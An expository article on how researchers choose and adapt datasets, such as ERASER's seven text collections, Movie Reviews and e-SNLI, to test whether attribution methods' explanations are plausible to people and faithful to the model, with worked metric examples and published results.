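# Choosing datasets to evaluate explanation methods when no ideal benchmark is available

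## What an ideal test of explanation methods needs, and why it is rarely available

An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a word, an image region or a table column, for its contribution to a model's output. People use the scores to debug models, to look for dependence on things a model ought to ignore, and to justify decisions to the people affected. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these methods needs to test it, and much of the difficulty is finding data to test it on.

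### Scoring the words of a film review

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, might label this invented review positive with a confidence of 0.90: "The plot is thin, but the two leads are wonderful and I would happily watch it again. 8/10." An attribution method then assigns a number to each of the 18 words. "Wonderful" might receive 0.31 and "thin" −0.12, meaning that "wonderful" pushed the model towards "positive" and "thin" pushed it away.

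Methods differ in how they compute the scores. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes when the values that represent a word change slightly. Occlusion removes or masks one piece of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. LIME runs the model on many copies of the review with random words missing, fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, and uses the weights as scores. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average change in the output when a word is added to the review, taken over every possible order of adding the words one by one. Attention scores are the weights a transformer (the design behind most current language models) uses to mix information from different words. Researchers disagree about whether these weights measure importance.

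### Convincing explanations and correct ones

To judge such scores, researchers often compare them with a human rationale, meaning the words, sentences or image regions that a person marked as the reason for a label. Collecting these rationales goes back to *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which used them to train better classifiers from fewer examples, not to test explanations. Annotators highlighted the words in a film review that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it. The guidelines told them, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything," so thoroughness varied, and the averages of four annotators ranged from 5 to 11 rationales per review. An exhaustive rationale marks all the evidence for the label. If a test uses rationales that are not exhaustive, a method that picks out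 real but unmarked evidence looks wrong.

In the invented review, an annotator might mark "the two leads are wonderful" and "would happily watch it again". An explanation that highlights the same words is plausible, because it agrees with what people consider the reason, but it is faithful only if it reflects what the model relied on. Suppose the classifier had learned to look mainly for numerical ratings and based its verdict on "8/10". The highlighted praise would still convince a reader, but it would be wrong about the model. A reader who trusted it would not know that the classifier might misjudge a hostile review that mentions another critic's score of 8/10.

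Some classifiers do have this habit. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues trained a sentiment model on reviews from the film site IMDb and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Replacing each rating with ten minus its value flipped 34%, and giving positive reviews a 1 and negative reviews a 10 flipped 38%. The model therefore relied on the ratings, but it also used the prose, since most predictions did not change. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) used a different technique and raised a similar suspicion. Small edits that reversed an IMDb classifier's decision removed and inserted ratings more often than would be expected from how often ratings appear in the reviews.

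Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because nothing in it gives the judge reason to doubt it. The same concern now applies to language models' written explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

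### Measuring agreement with people

The common measures for text come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark assembled from seven existing text datasets. Three of these measures compare an explanation with a human rationale, so they assess plausibility.

Token F1 compares individual words (strictly, tokens, the units into which software splits a text). If a method selects "two leads are wonderful" and "8/10" in the review above, four of its five words are among the ten that the annotator marked. Precision, the share of selected words that are correct, is 4/5, or 0.80. Recall, the share of marked words that the method selected, is 4/10, or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.53 here.

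Intersection-over-union F1 compares whole passages and lets them match even if their boundaries differ somewhat. The overlap between two passages is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. The method's "two leads are wonderful" shares four words with the annotator's five-word phrase, so the overlap is 4/5. DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match. The method's other selection, "8/10", and the annotator's other phrase have no match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

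Both measures need a yes-or-no selection, but most attribution methods produce graded scores. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids choosing a single cut-off by computing precision and recall at every threshold, from the highest score to the lowest. A method that ranks every marked word above every unmarked word gets 1. A random ranking gets roughly the share of words that the annotator marked, which is 10/18, or 0.56, in this short review and about 0.10 in a long review where the annotator marked a tenth of the text. A score of 0.50 would therefore be no better than chance on the short review but very good on the long one.

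### Measuring reliance by removing words

Faithfulness calls for experiments on the model. DeYoung and colleagues use two, both built on the model's confidence in the class that it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the top-scored words

sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the top-scored words alone

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be calculated without human rationales. Suppose a method's top words in the invented review are "wonderful", "happily" and "8/10", and the model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without those words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the words are removed, 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and lower is better. The plausible but unfaithful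 explanation highlights the praise and leaves out the rating. If confidence is 0.86 without the praise and 0.55 with only the praise, comprehensiveness is 0.04 and sufficiency is 0.35, so this explanation does poorly on both measures.

The result depends on how many words one removes. For their single-step version, DeYoung and colleagues remove as many as people marked on average in the dataset concerned. Their alternative is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average change in the model's output as parts are removed in order of their scores. They take out the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the falls in confidence. With B removal steps,

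AOPC = (d₀ + d₁ + … + d_B) / (B + 1),

where d_k is the fall in confidence after step k and d₀, with nothing removed, is zero. Imagine a full-length review on which confidence starts at 0.90 and goes to 0.88, 0.80, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.25 over the five steps. The falls are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.65. They add up to 1.52, and dividing by six gives an AOPC of 0.25. A method that placed the decisive words in the top 1% would produce a large fall at once and a higher average. The same averaging works for sufficiency, with tokens kept instead of removed.

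These scores are indirect evidence. A review with words removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall simply because the text is unfamiliar. Sarpong and Commey describe training a fresh model on the altered texts as one remedy, but this requires a full training run for every measurement. Removal can also understate a word's importance when the text is redundant. If "wonderful" and "8/10" would each suffice for a positive verdict, removing either one changes little, although the model uses both. Such redundancy violates an assumption of removal tests identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Later work has not produced an agreed replacement. According to the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that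 rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

Methods can also rank in opposite orders on agreement with human rationales and on removal tests. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention and LIME on the same model and the same film reviews. Attention matched human rationales better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, averaged over the removal steps, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

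### Four requirements

An ideal test would have many examples, because attribution scores vary widely from one input to the next. Suppose one method beats another by 0.03 on average across a set of reviews, and the gap varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 50 reviews, the standard error of the average is 0.035, which is larger than the gap itself. With 1,000 reviews, it is 0.008, which is small enough to detect the gap.

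An ideal test would also have ground truth, the correct explanation against which to check a method's scores. This is the hardest requirement to meet when testing faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human rationales do not solve this problem, because they record why a label is right. They are least useful when the model predicts the wrong label, which is often when somebody wants an explanation.

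Even with complete knowledge of a model, there may be more than one correct explanation of its output. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs start at 0, each gets half the credit, because changing only one leaves the output at 0. If the first starts at 1 and the second at 0, the second gets all the credit. Researchers therefore have to specify the starting point when they define a ground truth. They can come closer to an ideal test by inserting signals, called planted features, into the data so that they know what a trained model should rely on, but they are then testing on altered data.

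An ideal test needs enough training data to produce a good model, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. If a model has barely learned its task, its output may depend on little in the text that a method could recover, making good methods hard to tell from bad ones. In experiments by DeYoung and colleagues, a model that read articles on medical trials reached an F1 of only 0.429. Three attribution methods scored between −0.002 and 0.046 on comprehensiveness there, against −0.001 for random scores. On film reviews, where the model reached an F1 of 0.970, the same three methods scored between 0.129 and 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores. The two datasets also differ in text length and model type, so the gap can't be attributed to model quality alone, but DeYoung and colleagues likewise concluded that weak models leave only marginal differences between methods.

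Finally, the test would use one metric that means the same on every dataset. Without it, results from one dataset cannot support or contradict results from another. As the precision-recall example above showed, the length of a text can change what a score means, and removal scores also depend on the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Few came with a threshold for what counts as a good explanation. The largest group, with 119 references, consisted of tests on datasets that supply a correct or annotated explanation, which suggests that researchers strongly want ground truth and have had to build many versions of it.

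### Where the requirements conflict

Ground truth from people costs money for every test example. Three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long to mark rationales along with the label as to give the label alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. Exhaustive marking costs more for specialist texts. DeYoung and colleagues paid $8.50 an hour for film reviews, which took about five minutes each, or about 70 cents per review and annotator. The articles on medical trials needed medical professionals, who spent 31 minutes on each article at an average cost of $13. DeYoung and colleagues paid for 125 of these articles to be marked. At the same price, marking the roughly 1,900 articles in the training set would have cost about $25,000.

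Collecting human rationales at scale is expensive, so *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) uses a model to generate rationales. These can serve for training, but an evaluation that treated them as ground truth would only compare one model's selection with another's.

Computation limits the number of test examples even where annotation is free. A gradient takes a single pass forwards and backwards through the model. Exact Shapley values require the model's output on every subset of the words, which for the 18-word review means 262,144 subsets, and the number doubles with each further word. In practice people use estimates such as KernelSHAP, which fits Shapley values to a random sample of subsets. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured what that saves and what it loses. They ran KernelSHAP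 on restaurant reviews several times, changing only the random seed, and compared the resulting rankings of words:

| Subsets sampled per review | Seconds per review | Rank correlation between runs | Top-5 words shared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.47 | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| 2,000 | 33.40 | 0.37 | 2.45 |
| 8,000 | 123.29 | 0.63 | 3.73 |

At 200 subsets, two runs of the same method on the same review share about one of their top five words. A test at that setting would largely measure sampling noise, and testers might wrongly blame the Shapley value for it. At 8,000 subsets, a single pass over 500 reviews takes about 17 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The stability experiments by Yang and colleagues, on two sets of 500 examples, took more than 2,000 hours in total on such a processor. Testers with limited computing time must therefore reduce either the number of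 examples they explain or the reliability of each explanation.

Each query takes more computation when the model is a large language model. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), a KernelSHAP study of how adjectives in a prompt affect five language models, made about 1,425,000 model calls for 285 questions. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that the Shapley value assumes the same input always yields the same output. Users commonly run language models with some randomness, and the mathematical guarantees then no longer hold.

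The remaining conflict is between training and testing, because a text that a model has trained on is poor material for a test. The model may have memorised it, and if the training also used the rationales, agreement with them shows only that the model learned what it was taught. This hardly matters where labelled texts are plentiful, because researchers can train a classifier on labels alone and keep the annotated texts for the test. The film-review collection, however, has only 2,000 reviews. Zaidan and colleagues marked rationales in 1,800 of them for training and left the other 200 unmarked as a test set, which suited their purpose of measuring classification accuracy. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) used the same split to study the explanations themselves, so its test reviews had no rationales to compare the explanations with. DeYoung and colleagues later hired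 two people to annotate those 200 reviews.

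## ERASER: one benchmark assembled from seven existing text datasets

The 200 newly annotated film reviews were a small part of ERASER. Several research groups had already published texts with human rationales, but each used its own task, format and scoring, so nobody could compare results across collections. DeYoung and colleagues modeled ERASER on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two shared sets of tasks on which developers compare language models. They converted seven existing datasets to a common format instead of collecting an ideal one, and paid for new rationales on some texts where the old ones left evidence out.

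### The seven datasets

| Dataset | What the model decides | Training / validation / test | Average tokens | Exhaustive rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 7,958 / 972 / 959 | 4,761 | For part of the test set |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia article | 6,363 / 1,491 / 2,817 | 3,583 | For part of the test set |
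| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 1,600 / 200 / 200 | 774 | For the whole test set |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 97,957 / 6,122 / 6,111 | 327 | More or less, by default |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 24,029 / 3,214 / 4,848 | 303 | More or less, by default |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 8,733 / 1,092 / 1,092 | 28 | More or less, by default |
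| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 911,938 / 16,449 / 16,429 | 16 | More or less, by default |

Two of these datasets are smaller than they look. The e-SNLI row counts the two sentences of each pair as separate texts, but the dataset has 549,309 training pairs and 9,807 test pairs. MultiRC's 4,848 test items come from only 83 passages. The "by default" entries are the judgement of DeYoung and colleagues, although *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of such datasets, found that typical annotator instructions do not encourage exhaustive marking.

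The rationales differ as much as the texts do. A marked piece of evidence averages 1.8 tokens in e-SNLI and 110 in BoolQ. Rationales cover about 27% of an e-SNLI text but 1.3% of a medical article. Some also reflect the rules given to annotators. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word of the first sentence if it entailed the second, but could mark words only in the second if the pair was neutral. A sound model compares both sentences before it labels a pair neutral, but an explanation method that highlights words in the first sentence of such a pair will be counted as wrong.

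### Making the datasets fit

FEVER originally had a third label, "not enough information", for claims that the sources neither support nor refute. DeYoung and colleagues removed this class because there is no passage to mark as evidence for it. They also dropped claims with supporting evidence in more than one document. The remaining test is cleaner, but it can't measure how well a method explains a model's prediction that evidence is missing.

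In MultiRC, one question can have several correct answers, and the rationale is attached to the question rather than to each answer. DeYoung and colleagues turned every candidate answer into a separate true-or-false item with the same rationale, producing 32,091 items from 539 passages. As a result, when a model rejects a wrong answer, the sentence that showed it was wrong may lie outside the rationale. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, MultiRC's creators originally collected the rationales to check that each question needed more than one sentence to answer.

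BoolQ's creators had not kept the Wikipedia articles their passages came from. DeYoung and colleagues downloaded a December 2018 archive of Wikipedia, searched it for the closest match to each passage, and discarded items without a close enough match. They used the recovered passage, usually a whole paragraph, as the rationale.

ERASER was also meant to have public test sets, which ruled out using the hidden test sets of benchmarks that other researchers still relied on. For BoolQ and MultiRC, it uses the old validation set as the test set. It splits FEVER's validation set in two, and re-divides CoS-E's training and validation data into three parts. No FEVER document appears in more than one part. BoolQ's original training and validation data shared some articles, and ERASER keeps that overlap.

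Exhaustive rationales remained scarce. DeYoung and colleagues obtained them for all 200 film reviews in the test set, 199 BoolQ articles and 125 medical articles. The best-annotated BoolQ articles are therefore unusually short, at 800 to 1,500 tokens against a dataset average of 3,583. Three crowd workers annotated each of them, earning $1.50 per article apiece. An article took 21 minutes on average, so the workers earned about $4.30 an hour, which the team had not intended.

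The new marking raised the marked share of the medical articles in the validation set from 1.4% to 4.5%. For film reviews, *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports that the original rationales cover 7.2% of words and the exhaustive ones 31.4%. A method that found exactly the exhaustive evidence would therefore have a precision of about 0.23 when scored against marking as sparse as the original.

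### Agreement between annotators

DeYoung and colleagues measured how much people agreed on which words to mark, using the F1 score introduced above and Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Dataset | Kappa | F1 | People per text | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.871 | 2 | 24 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 3 | 9,807 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 2 | 99 |
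| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 | 2 | 96 |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 | 2 | 100 |
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 | 3 | 199 |

ERASER describes the agreement as substantial or better throughout, but the evidence for this is uneven. The highest kappa is an average over 24 texts. Its standard deviation across those texts is 0.196, so the standard error is 0.04 and the true value could plausibly lie between 0.78 and 0.93. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the benchmark team marked a sample themselves and compared it with the existing rationales. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which raises the figure. Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one medical professional read each article.

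These numbers are also a rough guide to how high an attribution method could reasonably score. On BoolQ, individual annotators reach an F1 of 0.617 against the majority, so a method that scored about 0.6 would match human annotations roughly as well as one annotator matches the majority.

### One removal test for short and long texts

DeYoung and colleagues used percentages for their removal test because no fixed number of words would suit both a 16-token text and a 4,761-token article. Removing 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens takes about 48, 238, 476, 952 and 2,380 from a medical article of average length, but only 0.2, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 8 from an average e-SNLI text. The first two e-SNLI amounts are less than one token, so the result depends on how the software rounds.

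Using percentages makes the procedure uniform, but the scores mean different things across datasets. Human rationales cover 1.3% of a medical article, so four of the five steps remove more than people marked, and the last removes half the article. In e-SNLI, rationales cover 27% of the text, so four of the five steps remove less. The averaged score therefore mostly measures the effect of deleting too much on one dataset and too little on the other. It also depends on how much any deletion changes each model's output, and later researchers have tried to correct for this by normalising the scores.

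### Weak classifiers on the longest texts

Long documents caused more trouble for the classifiers than for the metric. For the attribution tests, DeYoung and colleagues used BERT, a transformer that reads at most 512 tokens at a time, followed by an LSTM, which could combine the pieces. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a sequence step by step. They could not run BERT on the medical and BoolQ articles, so they replaced it there with GloVe, which represents each word by the same list of numbers in every context.

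The table below gives each classifier's performance and the comprehensiveness of three attribution methods. Performance is F1 averaged over the classes, except for CoS-E, where it is accuracy. Comprehensiveness is averaged over the five removal steps.

| Dataset | Classifier | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
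| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Every method stays near zero on the two longest datasets, while on e-SNLI, LIME reaches 0.437 against 0.081 for random scores. The weak BoolQ classifier explains much of this contrast. Its F1 is 0.471, and random guessing on a yes-or-no task gives about 0.5, so it has learned almost nothing. Suppose it returns "yes" with a confidence of 0.55 for every input. Deleting words will never change that confidence, so every attribution method will score zero, including one that correctly assigns no importance to any word.

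A classifier's score should be compared with chance for its own task. CoS-E's classifier scores 0.487, close to BoolQ's 0.471, but CoS-E has five possible answers, so guessing would be right only 20% of the time. The CoS-E classifier has therefore learned something, and the dataset does distinguish between explanation methods. MultiRC's classifier scores 0.655, which is mediocre for a true-or-false task, but LIME still does much better than random scores there.

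A competent classifier also makes an explanation method's low score informative. On FEVER, attention scores 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores. LIME reaches 0.212 on the same classifier, so attention missed text that affected the classifier's predictions. Attention's 0.010 on BoolQ doesn't support the same conclusion, because every method scored low there. Anyone choosing a dataset for a removal test should first check that the classifier clearly beats chance, then that at least one method clearly beats random scores.

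The two weak classifiers were also used on the longest texts and relied on GloVe. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) reran the comparison with BERT on both BoolQ and Movie Reviews, deleting the top 10% of tokens. The explanation methods included attention, LIME and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Comprehensiveness for these three methods ranged from 0.03 to 0.09 on BoolQ, where the classifier's F1 was only 0.584, and from 0.18 to 0.38 on Movie Reviews, where it was 0.924. The gap therefore does not depend on GloVe, but the comparison does not separate the effect of text length from that of classifier quality.

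DeYoung and colleagues also built a better classifier for the medical articles, a two-stage system in which one model, trained on human rationales, picks out evidence sentences and a second model makes the classification from those sentences alone. It reached an F1 of 0.708 on Evidence Inference. Using this system would not fix the attribution test, however, because the second model never receives the rest of the article and the first has already learned what people tend to mark. No single design suited texts of every length, either. A system that selects individual words matched human rationales with a token F1 of 0.692 on e-SNLI but scored zero on both Evidence Inference and BoolQ.

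### Rankings by agreement and by faithfulness

The opposite rankings of attention and LIME on film reviews, described earlier, recur on other datasets. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve for the same classifiers:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
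| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention agrees best with people on five of the seven datasets, while LIME scores best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six. The same method comes first on both agreement and faithfulness only on FEVER and e-SNLI. The sharpest conflict is on CoS-E, where LIME agrees with people less than random scores do but has three times the comprehensiveness of random scores. DeYoung and colleagues took these results as support for earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

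Attention's scores on the two longest datasets look suspicious, though. It scores 0.506 on Evidence Inference and 0.525 on BoolQ, where random scores get only 0.014 and 0.074, and the classifiers are weak. The way the area under the precision-recall curve is calculated may explain these results. If attention gave nearly all the words in a long text the same tiny weight, the only usable threshold would select every word, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of marked words. Standard software joins that point to a conventional starting point with recall 0 and precision 1, and the area under the line is (1 + marked share) / 2. If the random scores approximate the marked share, this gives 0.507 for Evidence Inference and 0.537 for BoolQ, close to the published figures. The match does not prove that this happened, but it is a reason to set both results aside. Attention then leads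 on three of the remaining five datasets, and on CoS-E its margin over random scores is 0.012.

Agreement and faithfulness can also be unrelated across individual examples. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three language models on about 400 e-SNLI examples each. For each explanation, it measured the overlap with the human rationale and how often the explanation beat random selections of the same size at preserving the model's prediction. The correlation between these two measures was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models. With samples of this size, a weak relation is still possible, but a strong one is very unlikely.

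Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two faithfulness scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that this invented review is positive: "I could not fault the acting. Superb." Its confidence falls to 0.50 without "not" and to 0.85 without "superb". Given only "not", its confidence is 0.45, and given only "superb", it is 0.88. "Not" scores better on comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the word is removed (0.40 against 0.05). "Superb" scores better on sufficiency, the drop when only that word is kept (0.02 against 0.45, where lower is better). ERASER's own results for film reviews include a mild case. The gradient method scores better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but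 worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097).

### The authors' reservations

DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best metrics, and they described how to measure faithfulness as an open question. They preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" and declined to favour any one measure. They published the test sets partly because they considered the choice of metrics unsettled, and they planned to collect hidden test data later.

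Hsia and colleagues later gave a strong reason for this caution. They trained a detector to recognise texts with words missing and added it to an ordinary classifier. The classifier still handled normal reviews, but when the detector recognised a review without its highlighted words, the combined model set its confidence in the original class to zero. On Movie Reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score for attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for normal reviews. A high score is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness if developers have optimised a model to obtain it.

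### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies tend to use only parts of ERASER, most often Movie Reviews and e-SNLI. Brinner and Zarrieß used only Movie Reviews, because their method, MaRC, selects connected stretches of text and most of the other datasets do not have rationales of that kind. They trained BERT on the labels alone and replaced ERASER's five removal steps with 19, from 5% to 95%. MaRC agreed best with the exhaustive rationales, with a token F1 of 0.473 against 0.428 for sampled Shapley values. The Shapley values scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.728 against 0.518 for MaRC, which Brinner and Zarrieß attribute to how closely Shapley sampling resembles the comprehensiveness test.

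*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit, kept the three agreement measures and both popular datasets but replaced the deletion tests with softened versions, which randomly weaken the numbers that represent a word instead of removing the word. On film reviews, a plain gradient method scored 0.251 on softened comprehensiveness and LIME scored 0.089, the reverse of their order in the original benchmark. The classifier was also different, so the new metric may not be the only cause. The results again split between plausibility and faithfulness. SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, led on all three agreement measures, while the gradient method led on both softened faithfulness scores.

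Other studies adapt the data or the formulas. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) uses machine translations of e-SNLI and FEVER into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) randomly samples 300 items from each of five datasets, including MultiRC and Evidence Inference, to save on the cost of querying models. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the model's original confidence.

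ERASER's original results include random scores averaged over ten runs, but no statistical test of whether an explanation beats chance. Basu and Chakraborty overstate this gap when they say that ERASER reports raw scores with no indication of whether random words would do as well. Their own test compares each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. They applied this test and ERASER-style scoring to the written reasoning steps of ten recent language models, using cut-offs they chose themselves. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of those the ERASER-style score was favourable while the comparison with random selections was not. The results also depended on how words were removed. For one Llama model on e-SNLI, attention beat random selections 86% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 43% of the time when they were replaced with words from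 other texts.

Large language models can classify a review from an instruction, so testing them requires no training set. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten such models, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, to label the Movie Reviews and e-SNLI test items and then edit each text just enough to reverse their own answer. They measured what share of the edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Larger models reversed their own answers more often and placed a larger share of their edits on marked words. Asking a model to name the key evidence before editing also raised that share but made the edits less likely to reverse its answer, so the explanations became more plausible and less faithful.

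## Two studies that divided scarce annotated texts between training and testing

Smaller classifiers, unlike large language models, need training texts for each task, and an annotated text used for training can't also be used for testing. Researchers with a limited number of annotated texts therefore have to decide how to divide them. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, had fewer than 1,800 annotated film reviews to divide. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, had almost 90,000 annotated cancer reports and used all but 2,446 for training.

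### Marked words instead of marked sentences

Atanasova and colleagues wanted to vary the attribution method, the task and the classifier design in one study, because earlier comparisons had usually varied at most two of these. They worked with text because human rationales for it are relatively easy to obtain. They found only one suitable image dataset, with 536 annotated boxes. Their three text datasets were e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and Tweet Sentiment Extraction. The last is a collection from the competition site Kaggle in which people marked the words that express a tweet's sentiment.

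In all three, the rationales consist of single words or short phrases. Atanasova and colleagues left out BoolQ and MultiRC, which mark whole sentences or passages, because those datasets would have needed other classifier designs. Sentence-level marking also fits badly with methods that score individual words. If an annotator marks a 20-word sentence and a method picks out only the two words in it that matter, the method's recall is only 0.10.

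This choice excluded tasks such as fact-checking, where the evidence is often a full sentence. Atanasova (2022), in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, returned to such tasks with a model that learned to give an answer and select evidence sentences at the same time. Training it to satisfy several of the 2020 study's criteria for good explanations improved its answers and its agreement with people. But without human rationales in training, the same criteria did not lead to good agreement, so this approach needs annotated texts for training as well as testing.

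### Making test sets out of training data

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Average tokens | Average marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 9,842 | 9,824 | 27.4 | 5.3 |
| Movie Reviews | 1,399 | 199 | 199 | 834.9 | 56.2 |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | 21,983 | 2,747 | 2,748 | 20.5 | 10.0 |

Only e-SNLI came with rationales in all three parts. Its training set has 58 more pairs than the ERASER version. DeYoung and colleagues list 911,938 texts for the ERASER training set because they count each sentence separately.

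Kaggle had published rationales only for the tweets in the training data. Atanasova and colleagues split that data at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. This moved about 5,500 tweets to validation and testing and still left almost 22,000 for training.

The film reviews were much scarcer. The dataset is divided into ten equal parts, or folds, nine of which the original annotators had marked. Atanasova and colleagues tested on the ninth fold and used the eighth for validation. They probably trained on the first seven, since their training set had 1,399 reviews, and left out the unmarked tenth fold, although a classifier that learns from labels alone could have used its 200 reviews.

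DeYoung and colleagues avoided this loss by paying a total of less than $300 for rationales on the tenth fold, which left eight folds, or 1,600 reviews, for training. Their test rationales are also exhaustive. The ninth fold has only the original, sparser marking, so methods that find unmarked evidence there get lower agreement scores.

### Mean average precision and the area under the threshold-performance curve

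Atanasova and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators by mean average precision (MAP). For each text, they ranked the words by score. At each word that a person had marked, they computed the share of words up to that point that were marked, and they averaged these shares. If a text has three marked words and a method ranks them first, third and sixth, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. MAP is the mean of this value over all test texts. It is closely related to ERASER's area under the precision-recall curve but avoids the problem suspected in ERASER with attention on long documents, because a method that gives every word the same score gets a value equal only to the share of words that are marked.

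They computed these scores for the correct label, even when the classifier had predicted another one. For a misclassified review, MAP therefore evaluates an explanation of a label the classifier did not predict.

For faithfulness, they replaced the highest-scored 10% of words in every test text with a mask token, a neutral placeholder, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. At each step they measured the classifier's F1 on the whole test set. The area under the resulting curve is their faithfulness score, and lower is better, since masking the words a classifier relies on should quickly ruin its performance. If F1 stayed at 0.80 throughout, the area would be 80. If it fell to 0.33 at the first step and stayed there, the area would be about 35. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts each F1 from the original one, which would make higher better, but the published numbers fit the description given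 here.)

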